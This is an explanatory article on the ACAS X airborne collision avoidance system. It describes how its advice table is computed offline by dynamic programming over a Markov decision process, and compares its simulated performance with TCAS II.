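# ACAS X: a collision avoidance policy computed offline, and what has been verified about it

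## What does ACAS X do, and what did it replace?

ACAS X is a family of airborne collision avoidance systems that track nearby aircraft and, when a collision may be less than a minute away, issue an instruction to climb, descend or (in some versions) turn. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded its development since 2009 as the successor to TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that most large airliners carry today. The main difference is that engineers wrote the logic of TCAS II by hand, as rules and thresholds, whereas for ACAS X they wrote a statistical model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties, and an optimisation program used these to compute the advice in advance and store it in a table.

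The name ACAS X also appears in a large research literature on neural networks, and readers often confuse those networks with the system that regulators have approved for airliners. The approved system reads its advice from tables. Researchers trained small neural networks to approximate prototype tables for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, and those networks became the standard test case for software that proves properties of neural networks. They are research prototypes, and a theorem about one of them does not apply to the equipment on an aircraft.

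### Advisories and coordination

Collision avoidance is the last of three layers of protection described in *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (Castle, 2012), which was written for the FAA. Before a flight, planners lay out routes and regulate the flow of traffic. During the flight, controllers keep aircraft apart over the next 5 to 30 minutes. Equipment on board covers the final minute, and it works without any ground system because it must help when the other layers have failed.

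TCAS II and ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, issue two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory (TA), spoken as "Traffic, traffic", prompts the crew to look for another aircraft and get ready, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it. A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction to manoeuvre, such as "climb" or "level off". An RA typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts the manoeuvre within five seconds, even if a controller has just ordered something else. Stall and ground-proximity warnings take priority over an RA, and the system issues no RAs within about 1,000 feet of the ground. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the US accident investigation board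 that this limit is why the airliner in the 2025 collision over Washington received only a TA.

When the threat has passed, the crew hears "Clear of conflict". Researchers use the same phrase, shortened to COC, more broadly, for any output that asks for no manoeuvre. (Real ACAS Xu equipment makes no such announcement, although COC is one of the outputs of the research networks that bear its name.)

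ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the other is called the intruder.

The ownship can receive an RA against any intruder with a working transponder that reports its altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS II or ACAS Xa, they also coordinate so that they do not both climb. If the ownship's equipment detects the threat first, it selects a direction from the geometry, say upwards, and transmits a message over the transponder link that restricts the intruder's equipment to downward advisories. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its advisory and the other reverses. EUROCONTROL remarks that "coordination" overstates this process, since the aircraft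 only announce their intent and do not negotiate. Its monitoring found that 80 per cent of encounters with an RA produced one on a single aircraft of an equipped pair, and only 16 per cent produced one on both.

### How TCAS II works

The central idea of TCAS II, which John Morrel of Bendix Aviation proposed in 1956, is to base alerts on the time left until two aircraft are closest rather than on the distance between them. That time is roughly the distance divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. A fast jet therefore triggers the alert further out than a slow light aircraft does, and the crew gets the same amount of warning for both. A series of collisions in the United States led to equipment that used the idea, and the country made TCAS II compulsory on larger passenger aircraft at the end of 1993. At least 25,000 aircraft now have it.

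Once a second, TCAS II applies a range test and an altitude test to each intruder. The range test compares a modified time to closest approach with a threshold called tau:

(r − D²/r) / closing speed ≤ tau

Here r is the range and D is a safety distance that catches intruders closing too slowly for time alone to give warning. Both tau and D depend on altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, tau for an RA is 35 seconds and D is 1.1 nautical miles; between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, they are 15 seconds and 0.2 nautical miles. For two airliners at 33,000 feet, 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, dividing range by closing speed gives 36 seconds, which would not trigger an RA. The modified formula gives 34.8 seconds, so the range test passes. If the aircraft are also within 700 feet vertically, or on course to reach the same altitude soon enough, the intruder counts as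 a threat. Further rules then pick a direction, followed by the gentlest vertical rate that achieves enough spacing.

People chose each of these numbers and each exception. The collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 is the clearest example of how an exception came about. A Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 both had TCAS II version 7.0. The Tupolev's crew received an RA to climb, but a controller who did not know about the RAs told them to descend, and they did. The Boeing's crew followed their own RA, which was also to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Version 7.0 could reverse an RA that was not working, but not while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, as happens when both descend together. Engineers added a rule for that case in version 7.1. It reverses the RA of the complying aircraft if at least ten seconds have passed since the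 first RA and at least four remain.

The standard for version 7.1 appeared in 2008, and Europe required it on all large civil aircraft from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision. Seven of those years were spent on rulemaking and refitting aircraft, which a new table would also require, so the delay can't all be blamed on hand-written logic.

### Why the FAA looked for a replacement

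In 2012 Castle listed the FAA's reasons for replacing TCAS II. He was writing for the office developing the replacement and so was arguing for it, but monitoring data support the main reason, which is that TCAS II issues many RAs where there is little danger. In airspace around airports, normal procedures that rely on pilots keeping each other in sight may account for up to 78 per cent of RAs, and aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart account for another 6 per cent. Typical cases are a light aircraft passing 500 feet below an airliner, as the rules allow, or two airliners on approach to parallel runways.

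A Flight Safety Foundation (2014) article on a talk by Castle reports that "more than 80 percent" of all TCAS II alerts arise between safely separated aircraft, whereas his 2012 document gives 84 per cent for RAs in terminal airspace only. Some of those RAs were justified, because a pilot or controller had made a mistake. In the 500-foot and level-off cases, about 80 per cent required little or no change to the flight path. But an RA during a parallel approach usually does require a manoeuvre, and can force the crew to abandon the landing. Too many needless alerts are also a safety risk, because crews may start to ignore them and cannot reliably tell at the time which alerts are needless.

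TCAS II was also hard to change. It grew over decades through adjustment and expert judgement, and its specification is pseudocode (a program written for human readers) whose parts depend on one another in complicated ways, so engineers who alter one part have to test extensively for unintended effects elsewhere. "A small set of people really understand the pseudocode," Castle told the 2014 meeting, and every improvement depended on them.

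The FAA also wanted to use better data. Most aircraft in busy airspace now broadcast their satellite-derived position and velocity about once a second, through a system called ADS-B. TCAS II can use these broadcasts to interrogate distant traffic by radio less often, but its threat logic does not use them. TCAS II also assumes its aircraft can climb at 2,500 feet per minute, which rules out many light aircraft and drones. Drones may also need to turn to avoid a collision, but TCAS II gives no horizontal advice.

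Conceptual work on optimised logic began at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in 2008, and the FAA chose this approach after considering an update to TCAS II and two other designs. The change was meant to affect pilots as little as possible. ACAS Xa has much the same displays and advisories as TCAS II, and pilots trained on TCAS II can use it without further training, according to RTCA (2024), the US body that writes the avionics standards.

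By June 2014, in simulations of the encounters Castle presented, the prototype had an NMAC probability about 40 to 60 per cent of the TCAS II figure and issued 30 to 40 per cent fewer RAs. The same article also reports a 10- to 20-fold improvement once separation has been lost, but the smaller claim seems safer to quote because it is tied to a described set of encounters. *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021) later compared the systems using a simulator from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and its partners, and also found generally lower NMAC probabilities for ACAS Xa.

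### The variants

RTCA has published minimum operational performance standards (MOPS) for four members of the ACAS X family, in most cases jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Equipment must meet these standards before it can be certified.

| Variant | Aircraft | Advice | Who carries it out | Standard (RTCA / EUROCAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xa | Airliners and other large aircraft | Vertical | Pilot | DO-385A / ED-256A |
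| Xo | Aircraft with Xa, in special operations such as parallel approaches | Vertical | Pilot | Same documents as Xa |
| Xu | Unmanned aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | Remote pilot, or optionally an automatic function | DO-386 / ED-275 |
| sXu | Small drones | Vertical and horizontal | Automatic function by default; a pilot can do it | DO-396 / none |

Xo is an extension of Xa that lets the crew designate one nearby aircraft, such as one on a parallel approach. The system then gives modified alerts, or none, for that aircraft while protecting against all others as usual. Xr is a variant for helicopters. Rorie (2023) explains that it is needed because TCAS II has blind spots directly above and below the aircraft, which matter little for aeroplanes but a good deal for helicopters, since they can rise vertically. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) opened the draft Xr standard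 for comment in March 2026.

The ACAS X variants differ in who carries out the advice. With Xa, a pilot normally flies the manoeuvre, although some Airbus autopilots can fly an RA. With Xu, automatic response is optional, and a separate standard sets the requirements for it, including a pilot override. The developers of sXu assumed an automatic response when they optimised the logic. The drone begins its manoeuvre within a second, whereas a remote pilot would take five to ten seconds to respond to a first advisory.

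### Policies, tables and proofs

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state a system can be in. TCAS II is therefore also a policy, written by people. The policy in ACAS X is synthesized, meaning that an algorithm produced it from a model and a cost function.

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, probabilities and costs. For the vertical logic of ACAS Xa, a state has five parts: the time to closest approach, the relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, and the current advisory. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. It also assigns costs to undesirable events, with a very high cost for an NMAC and a low one for an alert. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not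 on the history. The state therefore has to include the current advisory, because otherwise the model could not assign a cost to reversing it.

Dynamic programming uses the MDP to compute the expected total cost of each advisory in each state. The lookup table stores these costs at each point of a grid of states. In flight, the equipment estimates the current state every second. Because sensors are imperfect, this estimate is a spread of probability over possible states. The equipment then looks up the costs, adds others during the flight, such as those that suppress RAs near the ground, and selects the action with the lowest cost. In Castle's example, no alert cost 0.8 and levelling off cost 0.1, so the advice was to level off. The same inputs always give the same advice. The advice is the best available only under the model and costs, both of which people chose.

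A table of costs is harder to interpret than a rule, because an engineer can trace a TCAS II advisory to the threshold that triggered it, while a cell in the table holds only a number. Van Beek calls the ACAS Xa logic a black box, and mapped it by simulating encounters and plotting which advisory came up where. Developers also usually test such systems by simulation. They build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they meet, and generate large numbers of artificial encounters from it. This gives good estimates of how often failures occur, but it cannot rule out a failure in an encounter that was not sampled.

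Formal verification aims to do so. It is a mathematical proof, usually built or checked by software, that a precisely described system has a precisely stated property for every input in some range. The proof is about the described system, so if the real aircraft behaves differently, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to that aircraft.

What a proof shows about safety depends on the kind of property proved. An open-loop property concerns a single decision, such as that the output is "clear of conflict" (COC) if the intruder is far away and receding. A closed-loop property concerns the whole flight, such as that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) ever occurs if the equipment gives advice every second and the aircraft respond. An open-loop property can hold for every decision without guaranteeing a closed-loop one. For example, a faulty controller might alternate between "climb" and "descend"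 every second as an intruder approaches. Each output satisfies the open-loop property "when the intruder is close, the output is not COC", but the aircraft stays roughly level until the intruder arrives, so an NMAC can still occur.

Closed-loop properties also depend on factors outside the tables. In van Beek's simulations, the NMAC probability for ACAS Xa roughly doubled when any one of three settings became twice as bad: the chance that the pilot responds to the first RA, the average delay before the response, and the error in the altitude reading. Proving that the aircraft never collide requires assumptions about all three and about what the intruder will do.

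## How is the table of advice computed?

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the method in two reports for the FAA, ATC-360 and ATC-371. The first, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), considered a simplified head-on encounter in which the equipment could issue only one advisory and never change it. The second, *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011), added reversals, turning aircraft, variable pilot responses, noisy sensors and multiple intruders. The table sizes and costs below are from these prototypes. The tables in certified equipment were produced later with the same method.

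### States, actions and costs

The basic prototype in ATC-371 describes an encounter by five variables, each limited to a fixed set of values:

| Variable | Values on the grid | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship (h) | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, every 100 | 21 |
| Vertical rate of the ownship | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
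| Seconds to closest horizontal approach (τ) | 0 to 40, every second | 41 |
| Advisory state | The current advisory and the seconds until the pilot acts on it | 23 |

Multiplying the last column gives 8.7 million states. (Here τ is the time remaining, not a threshold for alerting.)

The prototype has seven actions. One is COC, and two are first advisories, to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The other four can only follow an earlier advisory, which they reverse, strengthen to 2,500 feet per minute, or weaken again. There is no "do not climb" type of advisory, although adding one would only have made the table proportionally larger.

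The advisory state includes a countdown to the pilot's response. When the equipment issues "descend", the state becomes "descend, four seconds to go", then "three seconds to go", until the pilot starts the manoeuvre. Each first advisory needs five such values and each later one needs three, because pilots in the model have five seconds to react the first time and three seconds after that. The two first advisories, four later ones and COC therefore have 23 values in total.

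The penalty is 1 for an NMAC, 0.01 for a new alert, 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthening. Each second without an alert brings a reward of 0.0001, which favors ending an advisory once the danger is over. These values were first chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", and engineers later tuned them in simulation. Only their ratios matter, since doubling them all would leave the advice unchanged. Ignoring the other small terms, an alert is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point.

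### How the model predicts the next second

In the model, an aircraft that is not following an advisory has a random vertical acceleration, drawn each second from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared (about a tenth of gravity). This applies to the intruder throughout, because the model treats it as having no collision avoidance system, and to the ownship until its pilot responds to an advisory. The ownship then accelerates at a quarter of gravity, or a third for later advisories, until it reaches the advised vertical rate.

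A bell curve has infinitely many outcomes, so the program replaces it with five samples. In one sample, with weight 1/3, neither aircraft accelerates. In each of the other four, with weight 1/6 each, one aircraft accelerates up or down by a fixed amount.

Each sample leads to one next state, which usually falls between grid points. The program divides the sample's probability among the surrounding points, giving more to the nearer ones. If the intruder would end up 130 feet above the ownship, the point at 100 feet gets 70 per cent and the point at 200 feet gets 30 per cent. The two vertical rates also fall between grid values, so the probability is usually spread over the eight corners of a box. This procedure is called multilinear interpolation, and it keeps the weighted average of the grid points equal to the sample's next state.

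However, interpolation blurs the motion. If the vertical gap between two aircraft grows by 4 feet each second, it should take 25 seconds to grow by 100 feet. On the grid, it instead has a 4 per cent chance each second of growing by the whole 100 feet at once. Interpolation also blurs the collision itself. The model counts an NMAC when τ is 0 and the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically, and the only grid altitude that satisfies this is h = 0, so interpolation counts a vertical separation of 50 feet as only half an NMAC. A finer grid would reduce both effects but make the table larger.

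Pilots vary in how quickly they respond, so Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, replaced the countdown with a chance of responding each second, 1/6 for a first advisory and 1/4 for a later one. The average delays are still five and three seconds, but some pilots respond at once and others take much longer. The advisory state must now record both what the equipment advises and what the pilot is doing.

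The smaller of the two versions tried has 13 advisory states and a 151 MB table. In it, a pilot who receives a changed advisory either follows it or stops following any advisory. The larger has 49 states and a 560 MB table, and a pilot who has not yet reacted to the change continues the previous manoeuvre. In simulation, the logic built for a fixed delay had more near mid-air collisions when pilots behaved differently from the model, while the logic built for pilots whose responses vary was less sensitive to how they behaved.

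### Working backwards from closest approach

With states, probabilities and costs in place, the program applies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here Jₖ(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s with k seconds left and then making the best choice at every later step. C(s, a) is the immediate cost, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that s′ comes next. The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The total cost of an action is therefore its immediate cost plus the average cost of what follows.

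The equation defines the costs at k seconds before closest approach using only the costs at k − 1, because each step brings the aircraft one second closer to that point. At closest approach no decisions remain, so the cost is 1 for an NMAC and 0 otherwise. The program starts from these costs and computes those at one second before closest approach, then at two seconds, and so on back to 40. This form of dynamic programming is called backward induction.

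Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point out that the number of possible trajectories in the model exceeds the number of particles in the universe. Backward induction accounts for all of them without listing them, because trajectories that pass through the same state have the same remaining cost from there. Their computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, and the one for the 8.7-million-state prototype took less than a minute.

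The program stores the cost of each action. Storing only the best action would take less space, but the aircraft is almost never exactly on a grid point, and actions such as "climb" and "descend" can't be averaged. The equipment therefore interpolates the costs between neighbouring points and then picks the action with the lowest cost. Only three or four of the seven actions are allowed in any one state. The table leaves out the rest and holds about 35 million numbers, which take up 263 MB.

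The same backward sweep can evaluate a finished policy by following the policy's own action where the optimiser would take the minimum. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos took eight seconds to compute the probability of an NMAC from each of the grid's 8.7 million states this way. They estimated that random simulation would need 17 years, at one minute per state. The computed probabilities still depend on a model of how aircraft fly.

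### A table worked by hand

A much smaller problem shows how the numbers produce advice. Let h be the ownship's height above the intruder in whole steps, and let τ count the steps to closest approach. Under COC, h changes by −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. "Climb" adds 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise leaves h as it is, and "descend" does the same downwards. Each step with an alert costs 0.06, and ending at h = 0 when τ = 0 costs 1. (Charging for every step of an alert, where the prototype charges for starting one, means that the state need not include the current advisory.)

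At τ = 1 and h = 0, COC leaves the two aircraft at the same altitude half the time, so it costs 0.5. Climbing costs 0.06 for the alert plus 0.25 for the 1/4 chance that h stays at 0, a total of 0.31. At h = 1, COC costs 0.25 because h has a 1/4 chance of drifting back to 0, while climbing costs 0.06. At h = 2 a collision is no longer possible, so COC costs nothing. The lowest costs at τ = 1 are 0.31, 0.06 and 0 for h = 0, 1 and 2, and by symmetry the same costs apply below the intruder.

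These are all that the next calculation requires. At τ = 2 and h = 0:

COC: 1/4 × 0.06 + 1/2 × 0.31 + 1/4 × 0.06 = 0.185

Climb: 0.06 + 3/4 × 0.06 + 1/4 × 0.31 = 0.1825

Alerting is cheaper, narrowly. "Descend" costs the same as "climb", so the program needs a rule for breaking ties. Working out the other heights in the same way gives lowest costs at τ = 2 of 0.1825, 0.075 and 0.015, and from these the costs at τ = 3 and h = 0 follow:

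COC: 1/4 × 0.075 + 1/2 × 0.1825 + 1/4 × 0.075 = 0.129

Climb: 0.06 + 3/4 × 0.075 + 1/4 × 0.1825 = 0.162

| τ | h | COC | Climb | Descend | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | Climb or descend |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.81 | Climb |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | COC |
| 2 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.1825 | 0.1825 | Climb or descend |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1075 | 0.075 | 0.3075 | Climb |
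| 2 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.105 | COC |
| 3 | 0 | 0.129 | 0.162 | 0.162 | COC |
| 3 | 1 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.216 | COC |

So the best action on a direct collision course is to wait at τ = 3 and alert at τ = 2. This rule comes from the calculation rather than being written by hand. Waiting is better at τ = 3 because the system can still alert later, and half the time the aircraft will drift off the collision course on their own.

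The timing of an alert depends on its cost. If that cost doubles to 0.12, the totals at τ = 2 and h = 0 become 0.245 for COC and 0.3025 for climbing, so the table no longer advises an alert there. At h = 1, climbing is still better, at 0.15 against 0.1525 for COC. The table now alerts when the aircraft are one step apart vertically but waits when they are level, even though level aircraft are closer. It waits because neither direction is better yet and one more time step will probably show which to choose, whereas an aircraft one step above the intruder should clearly climb.

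The full table has the same feature. For two aircraft in level flight, a plot of the advice has a notch near equal altitude, where the equipment delays its alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS II for years, because TCAS II has no such delay.

The plots also show that the basic prototype issues no first advisory during the last five seconds before a collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues had already found this gap in 2010 and traced it to the pilot model. The model assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so a later alert cannot prevent the collision and only adds the penalty for alerting. If the model gives pilots some chance of responding sooner, the alerts extend into the gap.

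### Aircraft that turn

The five-variable table assumes that the intruder approaches head-on at a constant speed, so τ is known. Real aircraft turn, and many that seem to be converging will pass well to the side. Describing horizontal motion requires three more variables: the range, the relative speed, and the angle between the direction of relative motion and the intruder's bearing. On the researchers' grid, these have 730,000 combinations, and the vertical variables and advisory state, without τ, have 213,000. A table of every pairing would have about 155 billion states and take up more than a terabyte.

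In *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoided this by splitting the problem in two. The advice is purely vertical, so they could assume it doesn't affect horizontal motion. Horizontal motion then matters only because it determines when the intruder will come within 500 feet horizontally. The method also requires that the costs depend only on the vertical state and the advice, and that the calculation stops when the intruder comes within that distance.

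The vertical half is the table already described. For each number of seconds k from 0 to 39, it holds the cost Jₖ of each action if the intruder arrives in exactly k seconds, plus one more layer for an intruder that does not arrive within that time. The horizontal half involves no decisions. It holds the probability Dₖ that the intruder arrives in k seconds, for each horizontal state u. Inside 500 feet, D₀ is 1. Everywhere else the program again works backwards:

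Dₖ(u) = Σ T(u, u′) · Dₖ₋₁(u′)

That is, the chance of arriving in k seconds is the chance of moving to some state u′ and arriving from there in k − 1. In flight, the equipment multiplies each Jₖ by the matching Dₖ and adds up the results, including the layer for no arrival. The two tables take up 263 MB and 222 MB, or about 500 MB together instead of the terabyte.

In one simulated encounter, the horizontal table gave a probability of about 40 per cent that the intruder would not arrive within 40 seconds. If it did arrive in that time, it would take 12 seconds on average. Descending had the lowest combined cost, at 0.00928, compared with 0.00972 for no alert and 0.0113 for climbing, so the equipment advised a descent. Three seconds later the intruder had begun to descend more steeply, so the equipment reversed its advice to a climb, and the aircraft passed 595 feet apart vertically. With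 TCAS II, the same encounter ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), although the alert came much earlier.

Across a million simulated encounters, the logic with both tables had 2 NMACs and about 540,000 alerts. When the researchers replaced the horizontal table with a single estimate, range divided by closing speed, the logic had 1 NMAC and 940,000 alerts. TCAS II had 101 NMACs and 995,000 alerts. The horizontal table therefore made little difference to safety in this test but prevented many needless alerts. The test favoured the new logic because the encounters came from the same model of random accelerations that the optimiser had used. The researchers called for more realistic encounters.

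The split has two weaknesses. First, two aircraft flying almost parallel can stay within 500 feet of each other horizontally for many seconds, but the calculation stops at the first of those seconds. To address this, ATC-371 repeats the last step of the calculation five times, so that an advisory can still have an effect after the intruder arrives. Second, the split assumes that advice does not alter horizontal motion, which suits ACAS Xa but fails for the horizontal advice of ACAS Xu.

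### Uncertain positions

The method described so far assumes that the positions of both aircraft are known exactly. In ATC-371's model of the TCAS II sensor, typical errors are 50 feet in range and 10 degrees in bearing, and altitude is rounded to 25 feet. A decision problem in which the state can only be measured imperfectly is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Solving this one exactly would require computing advice for every possible probability distribution over the 8.7 million states, which is infeasible.

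The prototype uses a shortcut that researchers call QMDP. A tracking program combines the measurements with the motion model and produces a set of sample states, each with a weight for how probable it is. The equipment looks up the cost of each action in every sample state, averages these costs using the weights, and picks the action with the lowest average:

best action = the a that minimises Σ b(s) · J(s, a)

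where b(s) is the weight of state s. The samples cover the horizontal position and motion. They also cover whether the pilot is complying, which the equipment infers from changes in the ownship's vertical rate. For the intruder's altitude and vertical rate, the prototype saves time by using a single best estimate, since the uncertainty there is small.

The table worked by hand shows why averaging matters. Suppose that at τ = 2 the tracker gives a 60 per cent chance that the ownship is one step above the intruder and a 40 per cent chance that it is one step below. Equipment that used only the more probable state would advise a climb. But the average cost of climbing is 0.6 × 0.075 + 0.4 × 0.3075 = 0.168, against 0.1075 for COC, so equipment that uses the averages waits. It would alert if either state were certain, but a climb from below would take the ownship towards the intruder. Climbing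 has the lower average cost only when the probability that the ownship is above exceeds about 86 per cent.

A known flaw of QMDP is that it accounts for present uncertainty but ignores all future uncertainty, because the costs in the table assume perfect knowledge from the next second onwards. This makes the expected costs too low, and it can make waiting look better than it is, because the table assumes that one more second will reveal everything. QMDP also assigns no value to improving the measurements. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that this matters little for a system like TCAS II, because climbing or descending hardly changes what its sensor can detect.

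The argument is weaker for a drone whose camera or radar covers only part of the sky. *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, by Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, modelled collision avoidance with such sensors as a full POMDP and solved it approximately before flight with a general-purpose solver. Under the resulting policies, the drone manoeuvred somewhat more to make up for what its sensors could miss, which kept the collision risk low.

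Sensor noise removed much of the optimised logic's advantage in nearly head-on encounters. With perfect sensors, it had 1 NMAC per million encounters and TCAS II had 61. With realistic noise, the figures were 29 and 75. On a more realistic encounter model built from nine months of radar data, also with sensor noise, the optimised logic had about 7 NMACs per 100,000 encounters and TCAS II had about 14. The optimised logic alerted in 20 per cent of those encounters, compared with 50 per cent for TCAS II, but it strengthened its advisories about nine times as often. The factor of two on realistic encounters is a better guide to what the method achieved than the factor of 50 from the idealised tests.

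### Several intruders and coordination

Each extra intruder would add at least two variables to the state and make the table at least a hundred times larger. The prototype instead looks up the costs for each intruder separately and combines them in flight. Adding them would count the cost of the same alert twice, so the equipment would alert too late. A better method finds each action's highest cost across the intruders and picks the action for which that cost is lowest. In simulations with two intruders and noisy sensors, this logic had about half as many NMACs as TCAS II. However, it can send the ownship between two intruders, because each lookup covers only one intruder.

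To coordinate two equipped aircraft, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed a joint policy that selects the advice for both together, assuming both know the same state. With perfect sensors, the policy had fewer NMACs than TCAS II and about a third as many alerts. When the sensors were noisy and each aircraft used its own measurements, it had twelve times as many NMACs as TCAS II. In one simulated encounter, each aircraft's equipment estimated that its own aircraft was above the other, so both received advice to descend, and an NMAC followed.

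The best results came from a simpler policy. Each aircraft used the ordinary table, which was computed on the assumption that the intruder will do nothing to help, and used the existing TCAS II messages to rule out incompatible directions. With noisy sensors, this policy resulted in half as many NMACs as TCAS II.

### What "optimal" means here

Backward induction finds the policy with the lowest expected cost. In the simplest version, in ATC-360, that cost is the probability of an NMAC plus the alert cost times the probability of an alert. If another policy had the same probability of an NMAC and fewer alerts, its expected cost would be lower, which is a contradiction. So the computed policy has the lowest possible alert rate for the level of safety it achieves, provided that the model is correct and the calculation is exact.

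The table is optimal only for the grid version of the model, with its five samples and interpolation, so ATC-360 calls the result "(approximately) optimal". In flight, the equipment combines the horizontal and vertical tables, averages over uncertain states and merges the costs for several intruders. The optimality argument does not cover these further approximations, which the researchers tested in simulation.

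Errors in the model can change the advice, even though each table is optimal for the model it was computed from. The two models of variable pilots differ only in what a pilot does after the advice changes. In an encounter where the pilot is already descending as advised, the table computed from the larger model sometimes advises a stronger descent. The table from the smaller model never does so in the same situation, because in that model a changed advisory has a 3/4 chance of making the pilot stop following advice altogether.

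Moderate errors in the model seem to do limited damage. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested the basic prototype on encounters from the radar-based model, whose structure is quite different from that of the model used for optimisation. The prototype still had about a thirteenth as many NMACs as TCAS II, at almost the same alert rate. They also tried a cautious variant of the Bellman equation that takes the worst result over several models at each step. This cut NMACs by another two-thirds, with slightly more alerts.

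A situation that the model leaves out is a bigger problem. In 2012 an early version of ACAS X issued far fewer alerts than TCAS II overall, but over a third more during approaches to parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed the increase to the optimisation model, which did not include parallel approaches.

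## What did people still decide?

Engineers handled the parallel-approach problem by computing a second table for ACAS Xo, as Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*. The optimiser could not have made that decision, because it works on whatever model people give it. People also chose the variables that describe an encounter, the penalty for each outcome and the tests a table had to pass, and they wrote the software around the table by hand.

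### States, pilots and traffic

*Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) describes ACAS X two years after the prototype in ATC-371. The state still has five variables, but the grid now extends 4,000 feet above and below the ownship and covers vertical rates of up to 10,000 feet per minute. Engineers kept the grid to about 15 million points by using only 31 altitudes and 25 values for each vertical rate, so the points are further apart on average than before.

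The state leaves out the ownship's height above the ground, whether the intruder has a collision avoidance system, and how long the current advisory has been in force. All three affect which advice is best, but each would multiply the size of the table, so engineers handled them with separate code. They also limited ACAS X to advisories that TCAS II already used, which excluded turns from the optimisation, and modelled the permitted sequences of advisories on those of TCAS II.

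Engineers kept the prototype's random accelerations, although Asmar notes that they could use radar data to estimate the size of the accelerations. They also kept its average pilot delays. These come from the recommended practices of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, so they describe how quickly pilots should respond.

The encounter models that engineers use for testing are more realistic, but they also depend on choices. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (EUROCONTROL, 2022) describes one that EUROCONTROL's analysts built from 12 million flight hours of radar data. Where a radar record showed that a crew had received an RA, the analysts removed its effect from the track, because otherwise the simulated aircraft would already be avoiding each other. The version of the model for measuring safety contains only aircraft that pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally,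 while the version for measuring alerts extends to 5 nautical miles. Nearly all the data come from 2015 and 2016, and the model includes no future procedures, so EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service.

### What each outcome costs

The costs "encode the priorities of the CA community into numerical form", Castle wrote in 2012 (CA is collision avoidance). The prototype in ATC-371 had five of them. Asmar lists 21, which engineers had adjusted over several rounds of tuning. These are some of them:

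| Event | Cost | Relative to an NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 0.65 | 100% |
| Reversal | 0.008 | 1.2% |
| Strengthening | 0.005 | 0.8% |
| Alert when the aircraft are closing vertically at under 3,000 feet per minute | 0.0023 | 0.4% |
| Weakening | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Advisory requiring a manoeuvre when the aircraft are over 650 feet apart vertically and closing at under 2,000 feet per minute | 0.1 | 15% |
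| Prohibited sequence of advisories | 1 | 154% |

Some of these are rules written as penalties. A prohibited sequence carries a larger penalty than a collision, so choosing one is never optimal. The 650-foot limit is a threshold much like those in TCAS II, but it is less rigid because the optimiser weighs it against everything else and can still advise a manoeuvre that lowers the probability of an NMAC by at least 15 percentage points.

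### Code around the table

Engineers wrote the trackers that estimate the state the equipment looks up. One is a modified Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a prediction with each new noisy measurement. It estimates the intruder's altitude and vertical rate from reports rounded to 25 or 100 feet. Two more filters handle range and bearing. In 2019, SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, found that the trackers in a late version of ACAS Xa still underestimated the uncertainty in the intruder's position. It judged that this did not harm the performance of the system as a whole, because engineers had tuned the threat logic to account for the trackers' accuracy.

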